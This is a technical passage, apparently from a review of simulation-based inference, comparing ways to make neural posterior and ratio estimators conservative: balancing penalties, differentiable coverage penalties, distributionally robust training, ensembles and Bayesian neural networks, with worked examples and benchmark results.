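On the one-parameter Weinberg problem, Delaunoy and colleagues varied the weight λ from 1 to 32,768 with a budget of 1,024 simulations. With small weights, the posteriors were narrow, off-centre and overconfident. Coverage changed from too low to too high at a weight of about 25, so the default of 100 was more cautious than this problem required. From about 1,000 upwards, the estimator returned the prior.

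This collapse occurs because training measures balance on small batches, so even the exact posterior, which satisfies the condition perfectly, incurs a penalty from chance variation. Suppose that an informative, balanced classifier's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each half of a 256-pair batch. The sum of the two batch averages then typically differs from 1 by about 0.04, and the penalty averages 0.14 at λ = 100 and 1.4 at λ = 1,000. A classifier that returns 0.5 for everything has no such variation and incurs no penalty. Its cross-entropy is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, so at λ = 1,000 its total loss is lower than the informative classifier's.

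The same calculation suggests that some of the caution at the default weight may come from sampling noise rather than balance. The experiments didn't separate the two effects, but increasing the batch size while keeping λ fixed could do so. The calculation also means that a λ tuned for one batch size may be wrong for another.

Delaunoy and colleagues advise starting with a small λ and increasing it until the estimator becomes conservative. Because this procedure uses the coverage test to choose the network, the chosen network may have passed partly by luck, so the scientist should measure coverage again on new pairs.

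When simulations are very scarce, a network trained with the penalty can be balanced on its training set but not on new data. In the extreme case, a network that memorized its training set would return 1 for every matched training pair and 0 for everything else, which is perfectly balanced on that set. On new data it would return 0 throughout, and the sum would be 0 instead of 1. Delaunoy acknowledges that enforcing balance through a penalty can be a problem with very few simulations. For such budgets, *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method that accounts for uncertainty about the network's weights.

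### Extending the penalty to NPE

NPE has no classifier to balance. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, solved this by building one from the estimated density. The exact ratio of likelihood to evidence equals the posterior divided by the prior, so an estimated posterior q(θ | x) implies the classifier

$$\hat d(\theta,x) = \frac{q(\theta\mid x)/p(\theta)}{1+q(\theta\mid x)/p(\theta)} = \frac{q(\theta\mid x)}{q(\theta\mid x)+p(\theta)}$$

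Balanced NPE adds the balance penalty for this classifier to the usual NPE objective. The penalty is still zero for the exact posterior, so the solution with unlimited simulations doesn't change. Each training step needs more computation than in ordinary NPE because it evaluates the estimated density on shuffled pairs as well as matched ones.

The balance condition is stricter for NPE than for NRE. Because q always integrates to one, the network can't satisfy the condition by multiplying all its ratios by a constant. In the switch example, suppose the estimator gives probability a to whichever position the lamp shows. The condition then holds only for a = 0.5, the prior, and a = 0.8, the exact posterior. An overconfident estimate of 0.94 gives a sum of 0.92, and an underconfident estimate of 0.65 gives 1.02. At λ = 100 the penalties are 0.59 and 0.05, so the penalty discourages overconfidence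 much more strongly than a similar amount of underconfidence. This asymmetry may explain the cautious results better than the theorems do, although this is only one small example.

Errors on different observations can cancel even for NPE. If the estimator gives the indicated position a probability of 0.65 when the lamp shows "up" and 0.86 when it shows "down", the condition holds, but the estimator is overconfident for half of the observations.

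### The penalty as a chi-square divergence

The 2023 paper also rewrites the penalty in a way that shows how little it measures. Give each pair a label y, with y = 1 for matched and y = 0 for shuffled. Let π(y) be the true share of each label, which is one half, and let ϖ(y) be the average probability that the classifier assigns to it. The chi-square divergence between the two is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{y} \frac{\big(\varpi(y)-\pi(y)\big)^2}{\pi(y)} = 4\big(\varpi(1)-\tfrac12\big)^2 = \big(2\varpi(1)-1\big)^2$$

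The middle step holds because ϖ(0) and ϖ(1) add up to 1, so both labels contribute equally. Since matched and shuffled pairs are equally common, 2ϖ(1) is the sum of the two averages in the balance condition. The divergence therefore equals the squared term in the penalty.

Balancing compares the classifier's overall rate of "matched" answers with the true rate of one half. A weather forecaster whose predicted chance of rain is right on average over a year would pass a similar test, even if the forecasts for individual days were much too extreme.

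Delaunoy and colleagues show that the ordinary cross-entropy already contains a term for the same mismatch, measured by the KL divergence instead of chi-square. In effect, the penalty gives extra weight to one part of the existing loss. They hope this reading will help explain balancing and lead to new methods, for example with more than two labels.

One such case is contrastive NRE, whose classifier receives several parameter vectors with each observation and must identify which of them, if any, generated the data. The 2023 experiments used five vectors, and none of them was the source with probability one half. Balanced contrastive NRE computes the penalty from the same network's ratio for a single parameter vector, as in ordinary NRE. The paper also derives a version that covers all six answers (the five vectors and "none") but does not test it.

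### The Two Moons exception

Delaunoy and colleagues tested the balanced and ordinary versions of NPE, NRE and contrastive NRE on five problems, including SLCP, Weinberg, spatial SIR and Lotka–Volterra. They again used λ = 100 and five networks per budget. The balanced versions tended to be conservative on most problems. At small budgets they assigned lower log-densities to the true parameters than the ordinary versions did, but the difference largely disappeared as the budget grew.

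The exception was Two Moons, an artificial problem with two parameters, on which every algorithm was consistently overconfident with or without the penalty. Its simulator draws a point from a crescent, then shifts and rotates it by amounts that depend on the parameters. One of these transformations uses the absolute value of the parameters' sum, so two separate sets of parameter values can produce the same point, and the posterior consists of two crescents.

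The paper doesn't explain this failure, and we can't tell from a single problem whether the cause is the separation of the two crescents, their thin curved shape or something else. The result still matters to anyone considering the method, because Two Moons has only two parameters and two data values. Scientists can't assume that balancing will make an estimator conservative just because the problem is small, so they need to test a balanced network's coverage as they would any other network's.

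Laplante and colleagues, who retested balanced NPE in 2026, call penalties of this kind "largely heuristic". That seems fair, since neither the theorems nor the experiments show in advance when the penalty will work. But the penalty is practical to try first on an overconfident NRE classifier, because it requires only one more training run and no new simulations.

### Why normalizing flows are harder to balance

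Balanced NPE sometimes failed to satisfy the balancing condition it was trained on. The balancing error is the distance between the sum of the two averages and 1. At small budgets, this error was large for the normalizing flows on SLCP and Weinberg. The two ratio methods had smaller errors on all five problems.

Delaunoy and colleagues suspect that the prior is the reason. A ratio estimator multiplies its output by the exact prior, so it only has to learn how the data change the prior. A flow has to learn the whole posterior density, including the shape of the prior and any sharp edges. If it gets the prior wrong, the ratio q(θ | x)/p(θ) is wrong too, even for data that contain little information about the parameters. The ratio methods may also have smaller balancing errors because they can reach balance by rescaling their ratios, as in the switch example, while a flow cannot. In that case,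 the smaller errors don't necessarily mean better posteriors.

The proposed remedy is to start training with the flow equal to the prior, which is balanced. Each of the flow's invertible steps initially returns its input unchanged, and a fixed final step turns a Gaussian distribution into the prior. All the benchmark priors are uniform, so this final step applies the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which gives uniform values between 0 and 1, and rescales them to the range of the prior.

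If the network's weights were set to zero, the trainable steps would leave their input unchanged, but gradient descent learns poorly from that starting point. Delaunoy and colleagues instead set the biases to zero and divided the usual starting weights by five, so that the flow starts close to the prior. This reduced the balancing error, and with enough simulations the flow still learned informative posteriors. They also tried starting the flow from the prior instead of the Gaussian. This is easier to program because it needs no final step, but it sometimes performed worse, perhaps because flows work better from a Gaussian than from a uniform distribution.

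The fixed final step also prevents leakage. An ordinary flow can give probability to parameter values that the prior excludes, such as a negative drag coefficient. This is a particular problem for sequential methods, which would then run simulations at impossible values. With the fixed step, every draw falls within the range of the prior. Scientists with uniform priors may therefore want to use the step even without balancing.

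On SLCP, balanced NPE still gave wider posteriors than ordinary NPE as the simulation budget grew, while the balanced ratio methods came to resemble their ordinary versions. Delaunoy and colleagues expect a more flexible flow to give narrower posteriors. Balanced NPE also differs from methods that account for having trained on too few simulations. Delaunoy split the uncertainty of several methods on SLCP into its sources and found that balanced NPE widened the posterior of a single network, whereas ensembles also captured the disagreement between networks trained on the same simulations. A balanced posterior can therefore have about the right width on average without being wider for the observations on which the network is least reliable.

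### Models that only produce samples

The penalty requires the value of q(θ | x) at given parameters, which some estimators do not provide. One difficulty the 2023 paper identifies is that some methods, such as those that learn the likelihood, give the posterior only up to an unknown factor. One can still compute a penalty from such a model, but the exact solution need not be balanced, so the penalty could lead training away from it.

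Diffusion models and other score-based methods do not directly return a density, so one can't compute the balance condition from their output. For some of these models, one can recover the density by numerically solving a differential equation at each parameter value. Doing this for every pair in every training batch would take far more computation than the penalty in balanced NRE.

This limitation has become more important as such models have improved. *GenSBI* (2026) reports that flow matching gets consistently lower (better) classifier two-sample scores than normalizing flows on standard posterior benchmarks. It also says that flow matching tends to spread over the whole posterior, but calls this an empirical tendency, so coverage still has to be tested.

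A balance condition that uses only samples would extend the method to these models. Delaunoy and colleagues proposed this as future work in 2023, and Delaunoy still described it that way in December 2024. The 2026 survey of cautious methods by Laplante and colleagues mentions balancing only for NRE, contrastive NRE and NPE. For now, a scientist who finds a diffusion model overconfident has to use another remedy, such as averaging several models or recalibrating the credible regions after training.

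## Training against miscoverage and against the worst case

Balancing constrains one average of a classifier's outputs, but an estimator can meet that constraint and still be overconfident. Two later methods address overconfidence more directly. One measures coverage during training and penalizes errors in it. The other trains the network for the worst case among datasets similar to the simulated one, since a small set of simulations may be unrepresentative.

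### Making a count differentiable

Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues built the coverage test into the training of NPE and NRE in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (2023). This is difficult because the test counts how many true parameters fall inside their credible regions. Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when the network's weights change slightly, but such a change usually moves no parameter across the edge of a region, so the count stays the same.

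The penalty therefore starts from the density ranks uᵢ of the coverage test, which are uniform between 0 and 1 if coverage is correct at every level. For each training batch of N pairs, the procedure is:

1. For each pair (θᵢ, xᵢ), draw L parameter vectors from the prior. Compute the estimated density at each of them and at θᵢ.
2. Weight each draw by its estimated posterior density divided by its prior density, so that the weighted draws can stand in for posterior samples. The rank uᵢ is the share of the total weight that belongs to draws with a lower density than θᵢ.
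3. Sort the ranks from smallest to largest and compare the i-th one, u₍ᵢ₎, with its expected value, which is about i/N.
4. Multiply the average squared difference by a weight λ and add it to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{i}{N}-u_{(i)}\right)^2$$

For example, if the tenth-smallest of 100 ranks is 0.03 instead of about 0.10, the nominal 97% region misses about 10% of the true parameters.

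Drawing from the prior simplifies the gradient because the draws do not depend on the network's weights. It also suits NRE, which cannot sample from its posterior without MCMC. The density comparison in step 2 and the sorting in step 3 still block the gradient. The comparison gives only 0 or 1, so Falkiewicz and colleagues use it exactly to compute the penalty but substitute the slope of a ramp when they compute the penalty's gradient. For the sorting, they use an existing differentiable approximation.

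The formula above penalizes any departure from uniform ranks. A second version keeps only the positive differences, where u₍ᵢ₎ is below i/N, so it penalizes overconfidence but not underconfidence. An estimator that returns the prior incurs no penalty in either version, so training still needs the usual loss to keep the posterior informative.

### What the penalty can miss

The penalty measures coverage on the training pairs, where coverage tends to be better than on new data. As a network concentrates density on its training parameters, each one's density exceeds that of almost any other draw, so its rank approaches 1. The one-sided version counts such ranks as conservative and does not penalize them, even though the network may be badly overconfident on new data. The two-sided version penalizes them because they are far from uniform.

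A small number of prior draws can hide overconfidence too. Suppose the posterior covers a tenth of the prior's range in each of four parameters, or about 1/10,000 of its volume. The chance that any of 16 draws lands there is about 0.2%. All 16 draws therefore almost always have a lower density than the true parameter, so the rank is 1 whether or not the posterior is too narrow. Falkiewicz and colleagues list problems with many parameters as future work.

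### Results on six benchmarks

Falkiewicz and colleagues tested the penalty on six problems from the 2021 coverage study, at eight simulation budgets, with λ = 5 and L = 16. They trained each network five times and measured average coverage on 10,000 new pairs.

With the one-sided penalty, NRE was conservative everywhere except on SLCP with 1,024 simulations. It typically assigned a higher log-density to the true parameters than balanced NRE did, and came close to ordinary NRE. NPE was less consistent, and was not conservative on the gravitational-wave problem at any budget. On the M/G/1 queue, extreme data values made training difficult at the four largest budgets, and the log-density fell as the number of simulations grew. Falkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failures on SLCP and gravitational waves to a λ that was too small, and expect a larger value to fix both, but do not report trying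 one.

The two-sided penalty worked on only some of the problems. It tended to produce an S-shaped coverage curve, in which small credible regions contained the true parameter too rarely and large ones too often. Scientists who only use 95% regions could accept this, but the two-sided penalty also gave a lower log-density than the one-sided version.

On the Weinberg problem with 1,024 simulations, a larger λ made NRE more conservative and less informative, so Falkiewicz and colleagues recommend the smallest λ that makes the estimator conservative on average. Increasing L brought coverage closer to the stated level and also raised the log-density. With NRE on SLCP, the penalty roughly doubled training time on a GPU, while on a CPU the time grew in proportion to L. Delaunoy, a co-author, considers the coverage penalty more desirable than balancing but notes that it requires extra computation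 for every batch.

### The worst distribution nearby

Laplante and colleagues leave coverage out of the training loss. Standard NPE minimizes the average loss over n simulated pairs. Their method, distributionally robust NPE, instead minimizes the highest average loss under any distribution within a distance ε of the simulated pairs:

$$\min_\phi\;\sup_{\tilde P:\;W_2(\tilde P,\,P_n)\,\le\,\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta\mid x)\big]$$

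Here Pₙ is the distribution that gives each simulated pair a probability of 1/n, and W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Writing z = (x, θ) for a pair, it is

$$W_2(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Each π is a plan for moving the probability in P so that the result is Q, and the infimum comes from the plan with the smallest average squared movement. A budget of ε = 0.1 is enough to move each of 100 simulated pairs by 0.1, or to move one pair by 1 and leave the rest in place.

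Other measures of distance, such as the KL divergence, would mostly allow only the weights of existing simulations to change. The Wasserstein distance also allows for pairs the simulator could have produced but didn't. This matters for a network that has put a tall, narrow peak at each training parameter. Its average loss is very low on the training pairs but very high if the pairs move slightly, so its worst-case loss is high too.

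### From the worst case to a gradient penalty

Finding the exact worst case would mean searching for the most harmful displacement of every training pair at every step of training. Laplante and colleagues use an approximation instead. Let ℓ(z) = −log q_φ(θ | x) be the loss on one pair. Moving pair i by a small displacement δᵢ changes its loss by about ∇ℓ(zᵢ)·δᵢ. The average squared length of the displacements can be at most ε², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average loss can rise by at most ε times the root-mean-square gradient. The loss to minimize becomes

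$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i)+\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i)\|^2\right)^{1/2}$$

The gradient is with respect to the data and parameters, not the network's weights. It measures how steeply the log-density changes around each training pair, so the penalty favours flatter densities there.

A Gaussian estimate of one parameter shows the effect on the width. Suppose that all observations share a standard deviation s, that the training residuals have root-mean-square size r, and that the gradient with respect to the data is negligible. Up to a constant, the loss is then log s + r²/(2s²) + εr/s², which is smallest at

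$$s^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon r$$

Standard NPE would give s² = r². In the earlier linear regression example, the average squared residual was 0.8 on the training parameters and 1.2 on new ones, so setting ε ≈ 0.22 would raise the fitted variance to the correct 1.2.

The exact worst case for this Gaussian gives s = r + ε, or s² = r² + 2εr + ε². The approximation omits the last term because Laplante and colleagues drop a remainder of order ε², which they expect to be negligible in most cases. It is negligible for r = 1 and ε = 0.1, where the exact standard deviation is 1.10 and the approximate one is 1.095. But if a network has memorized its training parameters, r is zero. The exact loss would then keep s at ε, while the approximate loss lets s shrink to zero, because the slope at the top of a peak is zero however narrow the peak is. The penalty therefore reduces the benefit of memorization but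 does not rule it out.

### What the theorem guarantees

Laplante and colleagues prove that if ε is large enough for the number of simulations, then with high probability the true distribution of pairs lies within distance ε of the empirical distribution of the simulated pairs. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the expected loss on new data for all networks at once, including the one training selects.

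The expected loss equals, up to a constant, the average KL divergence that bounds the KL-based miscoverage. Reducing the worst-case loss therefore reduces an upper bound on miscoverage. But the constant depends on the true posterior, so nobody can compute the bound and use it to guarantee, say, at least 90% coverage.

The radius the theorem requires is also far too large to use. For Two Moons with 1,024 simulations, Laplante and colleagues calculate that ε = 8.90 would give the guarantee with 95% probability. They base this on a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 2.24, which contains at least 95% of the simulator's output. The cube's longest diagonal is only 4.48, so every distribution inside it is within the required radius, regardless of the simulation results. Even with 16,384 simulations, the required radius is 5.11.

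Adding simulations shrinks the radius very slowly in higher dimensions. When the parameters and data together have d dimensions, with d above four, the main term of the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of simulations. For a problem with two parameters and 39 data values, halving that term would take about two trillion (2⁴¹) times as many simulations.

A less cautious option is to estimate the distance between the simulated and true distributions by resampling the simulations. For Two Moons with 1,024 simulations, the estimate is about 0.129 and takes 34 seconds to compute. Laplante and colleagues leave this option's effect on coverage to future work and instead choose the radius ε by validation. For Two Moons, this gives values around 0.001, close to the smallest they allow. At that radius, the true distribution almost certainly lies outside the set of distributions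 considered during training, so the guarantee does not apply to the trained network.

### Tuning the radius

To choose ε, Laplante and colleagues set aside 10% of the simulations and train a network on the rest for each of ten candidate values. They pick the value with the lowest estimated KL-based miscalibration on the held-out simulations, then retrain on all the simulations. The selected ε usually falls as the number of simulations grows, but it varies too much between problems to be determined from that number alone.

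Estimating this miscalibration requires a classifier that distinguishes the observed ranks from uniform random numbers, given the observation. With only about 100 validation pairs, a flexible classifier would overfit, so Laplante and colleagues use logistic regression with two inputs, the rank and the total variance of the estimated posterior. They acknowledge that this limits the classifier's sensitivity. In particular, the regression has no term that lets the pattern of ranks vary with the posterior variance, so ranks that are too low for some observations can cancel out ranks that are too high for others, which the exact measure was meant to detect.

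On Lotka–Volterra with 2,048 simulations, this criterion still gave the coverage curve closest to the diagonal. Ordinary miscoverage at the 95% level was a poor guide because it kept falling as ε grew, which favoured posteriors that were too wide. Choosing ε by held-out log-likelihood worked well on both problems tested and gave slightly more cautious posteriors. It is also simpler, so it is a reasonable choice for a scientist who does not want to train another classifier.

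### Four training methods compared

Laplante and colleagues compared robust NPE with standard, balanced and coverage-penalized NPE on four simulators. They used SLCP with all five parameters, Lotka–Volterra with all four, Two Moons, and an inverse kinematics problem where the task is to infer the starting height and three joint angles of a robot arm from the position of its tip. They trained every method with five random seeds at each of five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 simulations, and measured coverage on 500 test pairs. All methods used the same normalizing flow and trained for up to 1,000 epochs without early stopping.

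| Method | SLCP | Lotka–Volterra | Two Moons | Inverse kinematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Overconfident | Overconfident | About right on average | About right on average |
| Balanced | Conservative overall | Overconfident at small budgets | Conservative, too wide at large budgets | Overconfident at small budgets, too wide at large ones |
| Coverage-penalized | Not reliably conservative | Mostly conservative | Mostly conservative | Mostly conservative, no result at 16,384 |
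| Robust | Conservative | Slightly overconfident at 1,024 | About right | About right |

Standard NPE was most overconfident at small budgets but remained overconfident at larger ones. Where its average coverage was about right, coverage sometimes varied substantially between runs, and robust NPE varied less. Robust NPE also had the best held-out log-likelihood overall. Coverage-penalized NPE often became numerically unstable, and when it did, Laplante and colleagues kept the network from the last stable epoch.

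Tuning by validation does not ensure conservative coverage, because the tuning criterion treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Robust NPE failed to produce a conservative posterior on Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations. Laplante and colleagues then tried a criterion that also rewards larger values of ε. This made the posterior conservative and slightly improved the log-likelihood, but they report it only for this case.

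The comparison favours robust NPE because Laplante and colleagues tuned its ε separately for each problem and budget, but kept the recommended weights for the other penalties. They also tuned the competing methods in two cases where coverage was poor. On Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, tuning did not change the coverage of coverage-penalized NPE. On SLCP with 1,024 simulations, it clearly improved the log-likelihood of balanced NPE, but coverage remained too low.

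Training without early stopping isolates the effect of the loss but puts standard NPE at a disadvantage, since most practitioners stop early. On Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, early stopping made the methods more conservative overall and improved the log-likelihood of every method except coverage-penalized NPE, with a large gain for standard NPE. A smaller network also tended to help. Network and training choices may explain why balanced NPE was conservative on Two Moons here but overconfident in the 2023 experiments.

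There is also some doubt about which coverage penalty the comparison tested. Laplante and colleagues print the one-sided version with the difference reversed, as u₍ᵢ₎ − i/N, which penalizes underconfidence. This may be only a misprint, but if their code does the same, the results don't apply to the method Falkiewicz and colleagues proposed.

### A cosmology test with 1,000 simulations

Laplante and colleagues also tested the four methods on CAMELS, a public collection of simulated universes. The task is to infer the density of matter and the strength of its fluctuations from 39 summary values. Other astrophysical processes, such as feedback, can produce similar data, so a method can easily be overconfident in its inferences. They trained each method five times on the same 900 simulations and tested it on the other 100.

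Standard NPE was severely overconfident and had by far the worst log-likelihood. Balanced NPE had a better log-likelihood, but its coverage was still much too low. Coverage-penalized NPE did better on both measures, but its coverage stayed below the stated level throughout. Robust NPE had the coverage closest to the stated levels and the best log-likelihood.

With only 100 test cases, the standard error reaches 5 percentage points at 50% coverage. If an estimator's 90% regions have exactly the right coverage, the measured figure can easily fall between 84% and 96%. Averaging five training runs does not remove this error, because every run uses the same cases. The test is good evidence that standard NPE fails badly here, and reasonable evidence for the ranking, since all four methods were tested on the same cases. It can't show whether robust NPE is well calibrated or overconfident by a few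 points.

### Running times

At a fixed ε, robust NPE takes about 1.25 times as long to train as standard NPE on a graphics processor and about twice as long on an ordinary one. Most of the time goes into tuning, as Laplante and colleagues' measurements for Lotka–Volterra on a graphics processor show:

| Simulations | Standard NPE | Robust NPE, fixed ε | Robust NPE with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
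| 1,024 | 73 seconds | 93 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 16,384 | 14 minutes | 16 minutes | 3.6 hours |

For a simulator as slow as the stellar stream model, which needs about 11 hours for 1,000 runs, 25 minutes of tuning adds little.

Cross-fitting is another option for a scientist with few simulations, though it also takes extra training time. Regier did not test it against robust or coverage-penalized NPE, and Laplante and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so the choice depends on indirect evidence. At 10,000 simulations, cross-fitting helped most with 200 parameters and made practically no difference with two. Robust NPE was tested with at most five parameters, and its advantage over standard NPE was largest with about 1,000 simulations. Robust NPE is therefore the better-supported choice for a problem with few parameters and very few simulations, and cross-fitting for one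 with hundreds of parameters.

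## Averaging several networks and Bayesian neural networks

Balancing, coverage penalties and robust training all change the objective that a network maximizes. An ensemble keeps the standard objective and averages the posteriors of several networks trained on the same simulations from different random starting weights. If the posteriors for an observation are similar, the average is close to any one of them, and if they differ, it is wider. Bayesian neural networks extend the idea by averaging over a distribution of possible weights. Both methods tend to raise coverage, but the width they add depends on how much the posteriors differ, which need not match how overconfident they are.

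### How averaging widens a posterior

With M networks, the ensemble's density is the plain average of theirs:

$$\bar q(\theta \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} q_k(\theta \mid x)$$

To sample from this mixture, one picks a network at random and draws from its posterior. For NRE, Hermans and colleagues average the estimated ratios, which gives the same mixture because each posterior is a ratio multiplied by the same prior. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios instead can lose the disagreement between networks. If their posteriors are Gaussian with equal variance, the result is another Gaussian with that same variance, however far apart their centres are.

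Suppose that there is one parameter and that network k reports a mean mₖ and a variance sₖ². With m̄ as the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\bar q}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k} s_k^2 + D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}(m_k-\bar m)^2$$

The mixture variance is therefore the average variance of the members plus D, the variance of their means. Averaging also makes the mean more accurate, and by the same amount. For a true parameter θ,

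$$(\bar m-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_k (m_k-\theta)^2 - D$$

So averaging adds D to the reported variance and subtracts D from the squared error. If the members' reported variance falls short of their squared error by exactly 2D on average, the mixture has the right variance. A larger shortfall leaves the mixture too narrow, and a smaller one makes it too wide.

### Overconfident and honest members

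If the true posterior has variance 1 and each member's mean has an independent error with variance 0.36, the squared distance from a member's mean to the true parameter averages 1.36. An overconfident member's posterior might have variance 0.64, whereas a calibrated one would have variance 1.36.

| Ensemble | Reported variance | Average squared error | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
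| One overconfident network | 0.64 | 1.36 | 82% |
| Five overconfident networks | 0.93 | 1.07 | About 92% |
| Very many overconfident networks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95% |
| One honest network | 1.36 | 1.36 | 95% |
| Five honest networks | 1.65 | 1.07 | About 98% |
| Very many honest networks | 1.72 | 1.00 | 99% |

In the overconfident case, a large ensemble is exactly right, and five networks provide most of the correction. In the honest case, each network's variance already includes the error in its mean. Averaging removes that error from the mean, but the members' variances still include it, and the spread of their means adds it again.

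In the overconfident case, averaging corrects the coverage only because the members' errors are independent. If half of the error variance is common to all members, a large ensemble has a reported variance of 0.82 but a squared error of 1.18, and coverage is about 90%. If the members share the whole error, they all give the same answer, and coverage stays at 82% regardless of the number of members. Shared errors are likely in practice. An unrepresentative set of simulations causes similar errors in every network trained on it, and networks with the same architecture may all discard the same information in the data.

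The held-out log-likelihood does not reliably show whether the mixture has the right width. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, so an ensemble scores at least as well as its average member on any data. In the case where a single network has the right coverage, it scores 0.15 below the exact posterior, while the large mixture scores only 0.06 below.

### Ensembles of five networks

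In their study of seven problems, Hermans and colleagues also tested ensembles of five NPE or five NRE networks. The ensembles' coverage was consistently higher than the average coverage of the individual networks. In a further test with NRE on SLCP, coverage rose with the number of networks in the ensemble.

Some ensembles were still overconfident. One would expect this if the members' variance fell short by more than twice their disagreement, or if they shared much of their error, but the study measured neither. Hermans and colleagues suggest only that the ensemble's regions are larger because they include some of the uncertainty from training, and say the effect needs a better explanation.

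They also tried bagging, in which each network trains on N pairs drawn at random, with replacement, from the N simulated pairs. Bagging should make the networks differ more, because it varies the training data as well as the starting weights. Yet bagged ensembles did not always have higher coverage than single networks. Hermans and colleagues suspect that each network had too little data. Only about 63% of the original pairs appear in a resampled set, and the rest of the set is duplicates, so a budget of 1,024 simulations leaves each network with about 650 different ones. This may make the individual networks more overconfident, which can cancel the benefit of averaging them.

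Averaging networks is not guaranteed to raise coverage. Suppose one of two networks has collapsed to a narrow spike in the wrong place, while the other returns the exact posterior. The smallest region that holds 50% of the mixture's probability is the spike alone, which never contains the true parameter. The mixture's coverage at that level is therefore zero, while the average coverage of the two networks is 25%. At the 95% level, the mixture has 90% coverage, compared with an average of 47.5% for the two networks. An ensemble can therefore have nearly correct coverage at the high levels that scientists usually report and still fail at lower ones.

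### Mixtures of ten to fifty networks

Regier tested larger ensembles in October 2026 as an alternative to cross-fitting. Each ensemble was an equally weighted mixture of standard NPE networks, with 10 or 30 members on the synthetic problems and 10 or 50 on gravitational lensing. The table shows the reduced chi-square, which is below 1 when the posterior is too wide, and the gain in held-out log-likelihood from one network to the largest mixture.

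| Problem | Density family | χ²: one network | Ten networks | Largest mixture | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 8.0 |
| Gaussian | Flow | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 13.1 |
| Funnel | Gaussian | 1.51 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 45.2 |
| Funnel | Flow | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 49.1 |
| Mixture | Gaussian | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Mixture | Flow | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
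| Lensing | Flow | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 27.2 |

Log-likelihood improved in every row, but every mixture was too wide. At a chi-square of 0.20, the reported variance is about five times the squared error. On the funnel with a Gaussian family, averaging ten networks replaced a single network's badly overconfident posterior with one that was far too wide.

The variance identity accounts for these results well. On the Gaussian problem with a flow, a single network's means had a squared error of 0.306, and its chi-square of 0.98 implies a reported variance of about 0.31. Averaging 30 networks cut the squared error to 0.246, so D was 0.06. The mixture should then have a variance of about 0.37 and a chi-square of 0.246/0.37 ≈ 0.66, which is the value Regier measured.

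Regier also checked whether the mixtures performed poorly because all ten members held out the same simulations for early stopping. When each member held out a different tenth, log-likelihood on the Gaussian problem rose by 1.5 points with the Gaussian family and 4.4 with the flow, but the chi-square hardly changed. Cross-fitting avoids the extra width by first averaging the predicted means and then fitting the spread to the errors of that average.

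These findings are consistent with those of Hermans and colleagues, since both show that averaging widens posteriors. Hermans and colleagues inferred at most three parameters and found that the added width was sometimes not enough. Regier inferred between 20 and 256 parameters, with networks tuned separately for each problem, and found that it was too much. Calling ensembles conservative as a class is therefore misleading, because whether the added width is enough, or far too much, depends on the problem. A scientist has to run the coverage test on the ensemble itself, because good coverage for each member is a poor guide to the coverage of their average.

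*Simulation-based stacking* (2023) fits a combination of several inferences of the same posterior, rather than weighting them equally, by optimizing a measure of the combination's quality, such as the average log-density of the true parameters. This can reduce the influence of a member that has collapsed. But like expected coverage, this measure is only an average over observations.

### A prior on the network's weights

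When simulations are scarce, many different networks fit them about equally well and then disagree on new data. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty explicitly. One chooses a prior p(w) over the weights w, and Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior over weights given the set S of simulated pairs. The estimate for a new observation averages over that posterior:

$$p(w \mid S) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} q_w(\theta_i \mid x_i), \qquad \bar q(\theta \mid x) = \int q_w(\theta \mid x)\,p(w \mid S)\,dw$$

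In practice, one draws several weight vectors from p(w | S) and averages the resulting densities. An ordinary ensemble is a crude version of this that uses a few separately trained networks in place of the draws.

Inference now involves two priors, one on the simulator's parameters and one on the network's weights. A common prior for the weights is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Delaunoy and colleagues showed in 2024 that this prior is a poor choice for simulation-based inference. Before training, the estimate is an average over networks with random weights, and that average need not resemble the parameter prior. On SLCP, they tried a range of values for σ, and none gave correct coverage.

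For example, if the weights are all close to zero, a typical flow returns nearly the same standard Gaussian for every observation. If the parameter prior is uniform from −3 to 3, the nominal 95% interval then runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and contains only 65% of the true values. The estimator is badly overconfident before it has used any data, and a few simulations can't be expected to correct this.

### Starting from the parameter prior

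Delaunoy and colleagues therefore wanted a weight prior whose average prediction is the parameter prior, which has correct coverage at every credibility level. The simplest such weight prior would allow only networks that return the parameter prior, but the estimator would then never learn anything, because Bayes' rule can't give probability to functions that the weight prior rules out.

They instead use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the function f(θ, x) is a candidate posterior density. Its mean is set to the parameter prior, and a kernel K controls how far f strays from that mean and how smoothly it varies:

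$$f \sim \mathcal{GP}\big(p(\theta),\,K\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}\big[f(\theta,x)\big] = p(\theta)$$

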